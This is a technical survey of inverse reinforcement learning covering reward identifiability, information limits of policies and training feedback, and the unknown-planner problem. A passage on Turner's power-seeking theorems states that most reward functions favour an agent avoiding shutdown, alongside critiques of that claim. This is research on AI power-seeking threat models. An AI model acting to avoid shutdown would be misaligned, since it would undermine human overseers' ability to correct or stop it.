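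Finding the reward for each step from the totals for whole paths is a problem in linear algebra. Each path's total is the sum of the rewards along it, so each path gives an equation, and the step rewards can be found if enough of these equations are independent. Kim and colleagues study this for tasks with a deadline, and Cao and colleagues extend the results to random environments. Deadlines help because the agent's policy changes as time runs out. The last decision depends only on immediate reward, while earlier decisions also depend on later rewards.

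In the two-state world, two decisions are enough for an observer to recover the original reward up to a constant. A soft-optimal agent with α = 1 and γ = 0.5 starts in A, and the task ends after its second choice. If it is in A for that last choice, it stays or moves with equal probability, so both actions must have the same reward. If it is in B, it stays 73% of the time, so the reward for staying is 1 higher than the reward for moving. These probabilities don't reveal how rewards in A compare with rewards in B, but the first choice does. The agent moves 58% of the time, and because both actions in A have the same reward, this preference must come from the value of the next state. The equations hold only if moving out of B has the same reward as either action in A.

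For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the agent can stay in its starting state and has at least one more step than it needs to reach the farthest state. Their general condition requires that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps. This rules out environments that run on a fixed schedule, such as one where the agent is always in one group of states at even steps and in another at odd steps. Adding a bonus to every state in one group would not change the agent's behaviour, because it would collect the bonus on the same schedule whatever it did.

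The method requires many attempts, because each attempt contains only one last decision. The observer must also know when the deadline falls and what reward, if any, the final state brings, and must assume that the rewards do not change over time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow the reward to differ from step to step, and in their setting shaping remains possible despite the deadline.

### A second discount factor or a second environment

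Without a deadline, another agent can play the same role. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or live in environments with different transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues' formula gives two expressions for the same R. Setting them equal, with a tilde for everything that belongs to the second agent, gives

α log π(a | s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s) = α log π̃(a | s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ T̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′) + ṽ(s).

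The observer knows both policies, so the only unknowns are the 2n numbers in v and ṽ, and there are nk equations. Any remaining ambiguity comes from pairs of functions w and w̃ that one can add to v and ṽ without upsetting the equations:

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a.

Suitable constants always satisfy this, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. Cao and colleagues call the two decision problems value-distinguishing if at least one of the functions in every solution is constant. They prove that in this case either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, or no reward is consistent with both. If no reward is consistent with both, the observer can conclude that the assumptions are wrong.

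In the two-state world, any two different discount factors are enough. For staying in A and staying in B, the condition reads

(1 − γ)w(A) = (1 − γ̃)w̃(A) and (1 − γ)w(B) = (1 − γ̃)w̃(B),

so w̃ is a multiple of w. For moving out of A, it reads

w(A) − γw(B) = w̃(A) − γ̃w̃(B).

Substituting for w̃ and multiplying by 1 − γ̃ leaves

(γ − γ̃)[w(A) − w(B)] = 0.

If the discount factors differ, w(A) and w(B) must be equal, which makes w constant.

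The calculation is easiest when the second agent has γ̃ = 0, meaning it cares only about immediate reward. It picks each action half the time in A and stays 73% of the time in B. These probabilities give the differences between the rewards for the two actions in each state. The agent with γ = 0.5 moves out of A 59% of the time. Since the immediate rewards in A are equal, this preference must come from future rewards, which implies that v(B) − v(A) = 0.70. Putting this into the formula shows that the reward for staying in B is 1 higher than for staying in A, which is correct.

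Not every environment allows this. If the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, a bonus for being in a particular state doesn't change its choices at any discount factor. Cao and colleagues note that the actions have to affect the transitions differently enough. They prove that two different discount factors are always sufficient in a simple version of Kalman's problem with one state variable, one control signal and random noise.

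### Why nearly identical agents are of little use

A unique solution can still be very hard to estimate. In the two-state world, solving for v(B) − v(A) involves dividing by the difference between the discount factors. Suppose the observer solves the equations for moving out of A and for staying in each state, but overestimates how often the agent with γ = 0.5 stays in A by a quarter of a percentage point. The inferred value of v(B) − v(A) is then off by about 0.02 if the other agent has γ̃ = 0, but by about 0.8 if it has γ̃ = 0.51, which is more than the true value of 0.70. Reducing the standard error to even a quarter of a percentage point takes nearly 40,000 visits to A.

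Systems of equations that magnify small errors in this way are called poorly conditioned. Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity as the ratio between the system's strongest and weakest responses to changes in the unknowns, leaving out the constant shift, to which it never responds. When the ratio is large, the theorem still holds, but an observer with a realistic amount of data may get a reward that is almost arbitrary along the direction of weakest response.

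The numerical test used two well-separated discount factors, γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.25, in a world with 10 states, 5 actions, and randomly generated rewards and transitions. Given only the exact soft-optimal policy for γ = 0.95, an optimiser started from six random points found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. With the policy for γ = 0.25 as well, all six runs came close to the true reward, up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before. Because the policies were exact, the test confirms the theorem but does not show how well the method works with limited data.

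### What a second agent has to have in common with the first

The theorem requires both agents to have the same reward, but two people who differ in patience probably also differ in what they want. Whoever trains artificial agents can change the discount factor without changing the reward, but usually already has the reward function.

Changing the environment may be easier. Once the path out of A has broken, both actions in A lead to the same place, so any preference between them must come from immediate reward. The equations imply that watching a soft-optimal agent before and after the break determines the reward up to a constant.

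This relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the agent replans after the break. If it kept choosing "move" 59% of the time out of habit, the observer would wrongly infer that it was rewarded for trying. The second is that the reward depends on the state and action, not on the transition. If the agent had been rewarded for arriving in B, the break would change the expected reward for "move", and the two policies would no longer reflect the same R(s, a). Using a second discount factor instead avoids this second problem, because the transitions stay the same.

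Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition for two experts into a check that a computer can run before anyone collects data on behaviour. It uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, and it shows whether the experts' data could determine the reward up to a constant. The table of coefficients in the equations for v and ṽ must have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. This is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant remains undetermined. In the two-state world there are four equations and four unknowns, and the rank is 3 whenever the discount factors differ. Even when the table has the required rank, small errors in the data can still cause large errors in the recovered reward.

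Economists often avoid the need for a second agent by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Kang sets out the argument, which also goes back to Magnac and Thesmar. If the known action has reward 0, the formula for R gives

v(s) = γ × (average v after the known action) − α log π(known action | s),

which has exactly one solution. In the two-state world, knowing that "move" pays nothing gives v(A) = 1.76 and v(B) = 2.46, and with them the original reward. In Rust's well-known model of bus maintenance, the known action is replacing the engine. The assumption does a lot of work, and the policy can never contradict it, since the equation has a solution for every soft-optimal policy. If "move" actually paid something, the observer would get a wrong reward with no sign of trouble.

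### Environments that the observer chooses

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who can design the environments in which a perfectly optimal agent acts. According to Cao and colleagues, watching the agent in several suitably chosen environments determines its reward up to scale and a constant, provided the reward depends only on the state.

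Choices without noise can reveal the sizes of rewards. Suppose the worst state gives a reward of 0 per step, the best state gives 1, and a third state gives an unknown amount r between them. The experimenter builds an environment where the agent chooses once between going to the third state for ever and entering a lottery, which sends it to the best state for ever with probability p and otherwise to the worst state for ever. An optimal agent takes the lottery when p is greater than r. In each new environment, the experimenter sets p to the midpoint of the remaining range for r. Each choice then halves that range, so ten environments locate r to within a thousandth. This requires the experimenter to control the transition probabilities and the agent to plan optimally in every environment.

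Choosing the environment matters even more when it contains another decision-maker. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it with soft-optimal noise. In one example, rangers try to work out what poachers want. The follower's choices depend on each action's average reward under the leader's policy. If the rangers guard a site half the time, a poacher who gets 2 when it is unguarded and 0 when it is guarded behaves just like one who gets 1 either way. If they guarded it all the time, only the first poacher would stay away.

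Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from any one fixed leader policy lets a learning method guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss from misjudging the follower will be below a certain positive level. A leader who keeps changing policy to provoke informative responses can do much better. In one-shot games played K times, where the follower's reward is made up of d features known to the leader, the loss falls roughly in proportion to d/√K, and no method can improve the dependence on K by more than logarithmic factors. The result also assumes that the leader knows how noisy the follower's responses are and that the follower never misleads the leader to gain in later rounds.

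### Watching an agent learn

A well-trained agent makes many mistakes during training, even though its final policy may have almost none. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) infer the reward from a series of an agent's policies during training. They assume that the agent learns by gradient ascent, so each update changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. For a given policy, this direction is a linear function of the reward, so if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each observed update gives a set of linear equations for the weights.

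Suppose an agent in the two-state world has one adjustable preference between the two actions in each state, and starts by choosing each action half the time. Under the original reward, moving out of A is worth 0.25 more than staying if the agent keeps choosing at random afterwards. If the reward for staying in A is −10 instead, the difference is 12.75. The first update to the agent's preference in A is therefore 51 times as large under the second reward, although training leads to the same optimal policy in both cases.

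This method can't detect potential shaping either, because shaping changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount and so leaves the gradient unchanged. An observer who watches the learning process can recover the penalties that can't be inferred from an optimal policy, but still can't separate present reward from future value.

The observer also needs to know the learning rule. Without the step size, they can't recover the scale of the reward. Popular methods such as Adam divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, which would remove most of the factor of 51 from the first step. An observer who assumed such an agent was a plain gradient learner would conclude that staying in A was only a minor mistake. Someone who has only recordings of the agent's behaviour must first estimate its policy at each stage, and the agent may not stay at any stage for long.

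## How the structure of the reward changes what the policy reveals

A policy can give more bits of information about a complicated reward than about a simple one and still leave more of it unknown. Similarly, someone who learns five digits of a ten-digit phone number gains about 17 bits but knows only half the number, while someone who learns three digits of a four-digit PIN gains about 10 bits and knows three quarters of it. Whether an agent trained on a detailed reward, with different amounts in many places, has a more revealing policy than an agent trained to reach a single goal therefore depends on whether "more revealing" means more bits or a larger share of the reward.

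### A ceiling on the number of bits

Suppose an observer has prior probabilities for the possible reward functions, and therefore for the policies they lead to. Let H(π) be the entropy of the policy, which here measures how uncertain the observer is about which policy will turn up. The mutual information between reward and policy is

I(R; π) = H(π) − H(π | R),

where H(π | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the reward. If the reward determines the policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, nothing remains uncertain and the mutual information equals H(π).

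A deterministic policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies, and observing one gives at most log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information about the reward. This limit depends only on the number of states and actions, so it holds in every environment and for every kind of reward. With 100 states and 4 actions, it is 200 bits. A reward for each state and action, stored as 400 numbers of 32 bits each, can contain up to 12,800 bits, in which case an optimal policy gives at most 1.6% of that information.

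The ceiling does not apply to soft-optimal policies, because an exact probability can have any number of informative digits. An observer who estimates the probabilities by counting observed choices is still limited, since each choice among m actions gives at most log₂ m bits.

### When the environment is the unknown

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that an observer who knows the reward but not the environment gains exactly n log m bits about the environment by learning which deterministic policy is optimal. The proof assumes that the observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities and that the reward is a non-constant function of the state. The result holds whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a total over a fixed number of steps or a long-run average.

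The proof first shows that almost every environment has a single best policy. The difference between two policies' scores is a smooth function of the transition probabilities and is not zero everywhere, so exact ties take up none of the volume of possible environments. The proof then shows that each policy is best in an equal share of environments. For any two policies, if we swap the transition probabilities of their two actions wherever the policies choose differently, the second policy moves through the altered environment exactly as the first moved through the original. This pairs each environment where the first policy is best with one where the second is best, so all mⁿ policies are equally likely to be best.

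This argument doesn't carry over to an unknown reward in a known environment, because the observer can't swap where the actions lead. Swapping the rewards of two actions is not enough when the actions still have different destinations. In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, suppose the four rewards for states and actions are independent draws from one normal distribution. A direct calculation gives the probability that each policy is optimal:

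| Policy | Probability |
|---|---|
| Move in both states | 29.6% |
| Go to A and stay | 28.5% |
| Go to B and stay | 28.5% |
| Stay in both states | 13.4% |

Staying in both states is the least likely policy because it is optimal only when the two rewards for staying are fairly similar. If one is much higher, the agent does better by leaving the other state. The entropy of this distribution is 1.94 bits, slightly below the ceiling of 2. Other priors over state-action rewards reach the ceiling. For example, one can pick the best action in each state at random, then draw the state values and the penalties for the other actions, and build the reward from them.

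Harwood and colleagues' proof also implies, though this is not among their theorems, that every policy is equally likely under every non-constant state reward if the observer knows nothing about the environment. Seeing the policy then gives no information about which of these rewards applies. For example, a table with the entries "in A, press button 1" and "in B, press button 2" doesn't help someone infer the reward if they don't know what the buttons do.

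### Rewards for states and rewards for actions

In the two-state world, ignoring ties, only two of the four policies can be optimal for a state reward, so an optimal policy reveals at most 1 bit about the reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call behaviour such as shuttling between A and B "dominated" in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, because no state reward makes it uniquely optimal. If the reward can also depend on the action, all four policies can be optimal, and an optimal policy can reveal up to 2 bits.

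Suppose instead that the policy is soft-optimal, with γ = 0.5 and α = 1, and that being in B earns 1 more than being in A. Both states offer the same two destinations, so the soft value of B is also 1 higher. In either state, heading for B is therefore worth 0.5 more than heading for A, and the agent does it 62% of the time. An observer can recover the reward difference of 1 by dividing the log odds, 0.5, by γ. So this one policy determines the state reward up to a constant.

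For a state-action reward, the same kind of policy leaves two numbers free, v(A) and v(B). One combination of them is the constant that no behaviour can reveal, so the table leaves it out:

| | State reward | State-action reward |
|---|---|---|
| Most bits from an optimal policy | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers in the reward, apart from the constant | 1 | 3 |
| Numbers that a soft-optimal policy fixes | 1 | 2 |

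The policy can reveal more bits about the richer reward, but it fixes only two-thirds of that reward, compared with all of the simpler one. The gap can be much wider in larger worlds. With 100 states and 4 actions, a soft-optimal policy gives 300 equations whatever form the reward takes. These could determine 75% of a state-action reward, but less than 1% of a reward with a separate number for each of the 40,000 possible transitions.

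Assuming the reward has a simple form makes it easier to recover, and here the observer can check that assumption. A soft-optimal agent with a state reward must choose B equally often from both states. The agent with the original reward, 1 for staying in B, chooses B 59% of the time from A and 79% from B, which rules out every state reward. An optimal agent that goes to B and stays there would not let the observer rule out a state reward.

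### Sparse and dense rewards

People often call a reward rich when it is dense, meaning that the agent gets frequent feedback. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward, which is usually zero. A reward is sparse if this share is above zero but far below one.

Making a reward denser does not by itself make the policy more informative about it. In a corridor with a reward only at the far end, potential-based shaping can add a bonus for each step towards the end and a penalty for each step back. This makes the reward dense but leaves the policy unchanged.

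Reward density is also an unreliable guide to how hard a task is to learn. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small map with 101 transitions, 3 of which led to the goal. Disabling up to four unrewarded transitions raised the density, but an agent exploring at random then reached the goal less often. In another test, groups of agents had to get past laser beams and earned an extra reward for each crossing, either at once or up to four steps later. They learned better policies when the reward came sooner, although the density was the same for every delay.

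The literature on reward design uses "informative" in yet another sense. In Devidze (2024), *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an informative reward is one that helps the learner reach optimal behaviour quickly. Devidze also wants the designed reward to preserve optimal behaviour. A reward can therefore be very informative to the agent during training without making the final policy more informative to an observer.

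### Trade-offs reveal relative sizes

What does help an observer is a reward that forces the agent to choose between things it wants. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can collect either a reward of 1 or a more distant reward of unknown size x, after which the task ends. It passes up the 1 when x is five steps further off, but not when x is six steps further off. If the agent is optimal, then

0.9⁵x ≥ 1 and 0.9⁶x ≤ 1,

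so x lies between about 1.69 and 1.88. Two choices without any noise have located x to within about 11%. A more patient agent allows greater precision, because each extra step changes the discounted reward less. With γ = 0.99 the range is only 1% wide, but for x = 1.8 the observer would have to find the switch between 58 and 59 steps.

If only one state gives a reward, the agent does not have to choose between goals. The optimal agent takes the quickest route to that state whether the reward is 1 or 1,000, so its policy can show where the goal is but not how large the reward is. If the goal could be in any of 100 places, its location provides at most 6.6 bits of information.

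With two goals, the number of bits depends on the map. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells, with a reward of 1 at the left end and x at the right. There are about a million ways to assign "left" or "right" to the cells, but the optimal policies go left up to some point and right beyond it. Any other policy would somewhere make the agent turn back towards a cell it had just left, which delays the reward. Only 21 policies have the optimal form, so the turning point gives at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits about x, although the general ceiling for this corridor is 20 bits.

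All of this assumes the observer knows the discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.81 and x = 3.24 makes the same choices at every distance as one with γ = 0.9 and x = 1.8, because squaring both sides of 0.9ᵈx ≥ 1 gives 0.81ᵈ × 3.24 ≥ 1. Observing choices at more distances would narrow the combinations of discount factor and reward that fit, but would never distinguish these two agents. Even an observer who knows γ can learn only the ratio of x to the other reward from the choices, and so must know one reward to work out the other.

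### Assumptions about structure

An observer who has reason to expect a simple reward can look for the simplest one that fits the policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies this idea to soft-optimal agents that have a deadline and a reward that may change from step to step. Allowing the reward to change makes the ambiguity worse. In the earlier example with two decisions, the observer could recover the reward because it stayed the same. If it may change, the agent's 58% preference for moving at the first step could come from a reward for moving given only at that step.

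The sparsity prior favours the reward with the fewest changes over time. Finding the sparsest solution is usually computationally hard, but here an exact algorithm does it in polynomial time. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single unchanging reward can explain the policy, and starts a new period when none can. Because each period reaches back as far as possible, no other division has fewer changes. In the example with two decisions, the algorithm returns a single unchanging reward, because one is enough to explain the policy.

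The other prior assumes that the rewards at different times are mixtures of a few unknown features. In a table of rewards with one column per time step, the number of features needed is the table's rank, which is the fewest columns that can be combined to produce all the others. The method looks for the lowest-rank table that fits the policy, using an approximation that a computer can solve efficiently. Shehab and colleagues report that, in small grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

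"Exact" refers to the number of changes, not to whether the recovered reward is the true one. Several rewards can tie for the fewest changes. For instance, a final period of only one step leaves one free number for each state. If the trainers changed the reward often but a constant reward could produce the same policy, the algorithm would return the constant reward.

Other rewards depend on what has happened before. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies reward machines, which are diagrams of nodes and arrows that track progress through a task. When the agent visits a labelled place, the machine moves from one node to another, and the reward depends on the current node and the label. In the running example, an agent must patrol four rooms in the order A, B, C, D on a 4 × 4 grid. A machine with four nodes can record which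 room comes next.

The agent knows the current node, but the observer sees only where the agent has been, so the method compares what the agent does in the same cell after different histories. If its action probabilities differ, the two histories must have led to different nodes. A program for solving logical constraints then searches for the smallest machine consistent with these differences. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay prove that histories of some finite length are enough to recover the machine, except for differences that never affect the agent's observable policy. The required length depends on the number of states and on an upper bound on the number of nodes, which the observer must supply. The proof assumes a soft-optimal agent and exact knowledge of its policy after every history up to that length.

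Such rewards also raise the limit on how many bits a policy can reveal. On a 4 × 4 grid with four directions, an optimal policy that depends only on the cell can reveal at most 32 bits. If it can also depend on which of four nodes is current, the limit is 128 bits, or less if some combinations of cell and node never occur. An observer who ignored the history would miss this extra information and might mistake the agent's different choices in the same cell for noise.

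### Actions that most rewards favour

An action is weak evidence about the reward if most rewards would have led to it. Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the probability that it is optimal when the reward is drawn at random. They prove that actions that keep more options open are often optimal for most rewards.

The proof uses a symmetry of the environment. Suppose going left leads to a small region, and going right leads to a larger one that contains a copy of it. For any reward that favours going left, swapping the rewards of the small region and its copy produces a reward that favours going right. So for any given set of rewards, at least half of the ways to arrange them among the states make going right optimal. In many environments, an agent that is shut down can reach only one state, so most rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

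The word "most" depends on how one counts. Turner and colleagues point out that if the reward is certain to be 1 for a state on the left and 0 elsewhere, then going left is certain to be optimal. Their result counts rearrangements of rewards and does not show which rewards people use. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the minimum fraction for one small world from half to three-quarters, and shows that environments with more symmetry can give larger fractions.

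If all rearrangements are equally likely and an action is optimal for a share p of them, seeing an optimal agent take it gives log₂(1/p) bits of information. For example, an agent might have to settle in one of four rooms with different rewards, where one door leads to a single room and another leads to a hall with the other three. The best room is equally likely to be any of the four, so the hall is the right choice three-quarters of the time, and entering it gives only about 0.4 bits. The choice of room within the hall then gives about 1.6 more. Taking the single-room door gives the full 2 bits at once.

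*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. If so, a policy of dying immediately gives about 20 bits of information about the reward function, while staying alive gives about a millionth of a bit.

An observer therefore learns the most about an agent when it turns down something widely useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example, although the paper uses it to question whether AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Refusing to steal money reveals a good deal more about a person than wanting it does.

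Turner later criticized this line of work as a guide to real systems. In a May 2023 note on the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he stood by the narrow technical claims but called the picture of rewards in reinforcement learning "cripplingly unrealistic". The theorems go directly from a reward to its optimal policies, whereas a trained policy depends on the feedback the agent received during training.

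### The limit set by training

A learner that has no direct access to the reward function can pick up information about it only from feedback. If the reward affects the policy through the feedback F and in no other way, then

I(R; π) ≤ I(R; F) ≤ H(F).

The left-hand inequality is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory that no calculation on a message can add information about its source. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies the theorem one stage earlier, to a designer who describes their true reward in a message of k bits. Any substitute reward built from that message contains at most k bits of information about the true reward.

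In training, a language model typically writes a long answer and then receives a single mark, pass or fail. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains that this mark conveys at most 1 bit, reaching that maximum only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1% or 99%, the mark is so predictable that it conveys 0.08 bits on average.

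Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives upper limits on the information that rewards can provide over whole training runs. In one of the company's own experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which yields at most 320,000 bits. If the pass rate had been 1% throughout, the limit would have been about 26,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, for at most 5.3 million bits.

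These totals are upper limits on what the model could learn about the reward, and it may learn far less. Suppose the trainers toss a coin to choose between two known reward functions. Even after a million attempts, the feedback contains at most 1 bit about which one they chose, because there was only 1 bit to learn. The other marks don't help identify the reward, though they may help the model find good answers.

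Finer feedback raises the limit on how much information each attempt can convey. The Oxford essay says a graded mark stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, but a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful ones. Marking each of 20 steps as pass or fail allows up to 20 bits per attempt. But if one failed step makes all later steps fail, only 21 patterns of marks are possible, so the limit drops to 4.4 bits.

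More feedback during training doesn't necessarily make the final policy reveal more about the reward function. In the two-state world, an agent that receives its reward after every step can learn all four rewards exactly by trying each action once in each state. Its optimal policy still carries at most 2 bits of information about them, so the limit here comes from the policy rather than the feedback.

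The size of the update can also limit how much a policy reveals about its reward. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 7,500 school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers. The model made 90,000 attempts, each marked right or wrong, so the feedback could contain up to 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so the trained model can hold at most 208 bits of new information about the reward. Accuracy on test problems still rose from 76% to 91%.

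The reward in that experiment compared each answer with an answer key, and 208 bits are far too few to store 7,500 answers. Someone who questioned the trained model could still reconstruct most of the key, because the model had learned to solve such problems before this training began. The limit on feedback therefore applies only to what training adds, and if the starting model already contained the relevant knowledge, a policy can match its reward much more closely than the feedback alone would allow.

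This may also help explain why so few bits can have such large effects. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the limit of about 1 bit per attempt but argues that these bits concern only the task being trained, whereas most of the information in ordinary text has little to do with that task. On this view, reward training works when the starting model is only a few bits away from the desired behaviour, and cannot teach something like a language from scratch.

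Trainers can also pass on information about the reward without using it in training. Suppose they train eight models with random marks, test them, and keep the best. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N finished candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the rule used to judge them, which is 3 bits for eight models. This does not limit how much the choice can improve the result, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

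## What proofs say when the agent's decision rule is unknown

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who does not. They call the agent's decision rule a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains everything about how the agent decides, including its skills, habits and biases. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy π, and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

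Many pairs fit. For the agent in the two-state world that moves in A and stays in B, they include these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Find the policy with the highest expected reward | 1 for staying in B |
| Find the policy with the lowest expected reward | −1 for staying in B |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving out of A, 1 for staying in B |
| Ignore the reward, move in A and stay in B | Any |

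The last row contains the proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. They call the proof trivial because a planner that returns the same policy for every reward is enough. The policy alone therefore doesn't restrict the reward.

This matters when a helper uses the inferred reward to choose a policy on the agent's behalf. The helper's regret is the highest expected reward available minus the expected reward of the policy it chose, both measured by the agent's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for rewards between −1 and 1. Whatever policy the helper chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, returns lie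 between −2 and 2, so the largest possible regret is 4 and the bound is 2. A helper that always takes the same action in each state could have the full regret of 4, because watching the agent can't rule out a reward of −1 for every action the helper takes and 1 for every action it doesn't.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) saw little new in the bound, because Everitt and colleagues had already studied agents that see a distorted reward signal, and the unknown planner has the same role as the unknown distortion. The reviewer considered the paper's second result, about simplicity, its main contribution.

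### Why simplicity does not single out the true pair

The first theorem is a no-free-lunch theorem, and such results usually matter much less once simpler hypotheses are treated as more probable. One might therefore expect a preference for simplicity to rule out a planner that ignores the reward and just happens to produce the right behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Conversely, a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for either of two degenerate pairs. One combines the planner "ignore the reward and follow this policy" with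 a reward of zero. The other combines the planner "take the action with the highest immediate reward" with a reward of 1 for following the policy. If the programming language can express these conversions in at most c extra symbols, the complexity of each degenerate pair is within c of that of the simplest pair that fits.

A preference for simplicity also doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner. Flipping the sign of the reward, and flipping it back inside the planner, takes only a few symbols. Whatever the true pair (p, R) is, some pair with the reward −R is about equally simple and produces the same policy, so simplicity can't be used to tell what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

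Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that for humans the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong answer. A pair that matches our judgements about human rationality has to specify how large a mistake each choice is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already records what people paid, but not which payments were mistakes or how large those mistakes were. Judgements about such mistakes vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people who had judged a well-known puzzle about risky choices sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

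The NeurIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, but found the authors' reply convincing. The conjecture is plausible for humans, but the case against simplicity only needs R and −R to tie.

### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The theorem does not hold in a language where the single symbol "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a very long program, but designing that language requires knowing the true pair. Because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, Armstrong and Mindermann state their condition in terms of the conversions.

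Another idea is to count running time as well as length. That seems to penalise the planner that compares immediate rewards, since it has to run the policy once for each action to find the one that earns the 1. But the planner that ignores rewards takes no longer than the policy. The comparing planner can also avoid the extra runs if it has access to the reward function's code, since it can then detect that the code merely wraps a policy and run that policy once.

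Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails too, because each degenerate pair keeps one of them as simple as possible. Some people have suggested requiring both to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each. They have not proved that every measure fails, but the suggestions so far are all weak because they score an explanation by its form, and R and −R have nearly the same form.

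### Why more environments do not help

A second environment gives the observer a second set of equations for the same reward, but when the decision rule is unknown, it also adds new unknowns, because the observer doesn't know what the rule does there. We can combine any number of environments into one large world whose state also records which environment the agent is in. The agent has a single policy for this world, so the first theorem still applies.

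The anti-rational planner follows the same rule in every environment, so it may seem less contrived than a planner with separate instructions for each one. An agent that maximises R and an agent that minimises −R make the same choices in every possible environment. If the path out of A breaks, for example, both become indifferent between staying and moving.

Seeing the agent in more environments helps an observer who is willing to restrict the set of possible planners, for example to soft-optimal ones. Choosing which planners to allow requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about the planner or the reward that observation alone cannot establish. For example, assuming that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random is enough to exclude the anti-rational planner.

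People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a few weak ones, combined with enough data, will suffice to recover the reward. Nobody has yet shown which assumptions would suffice. Skalse and Abate mention a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the planner from data that ran into significant practical difficulties.

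### Whether prediction is enough

Another NeurIPS reviewer replied that standard IRL methods aren't guaranteed to recover the true reward but still perform nearly as well as the demonstrator. That is a good answer when the aim is imitation, but it fails when the aim is to help someone do better than they do now, because that requires knowing which of their actions were mistakes.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, compares the problem with a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push all particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour either theory, and an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine built to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it used. A reader of the post gives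 the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. On one account, he would rather not drink it and does so only because of some limitation. On another, he really wants heroin, since he would enjoy it if he tried it, and he is making a mistake by not taking it. With a suitable theory of his irrationality, each account predicts everything he does.

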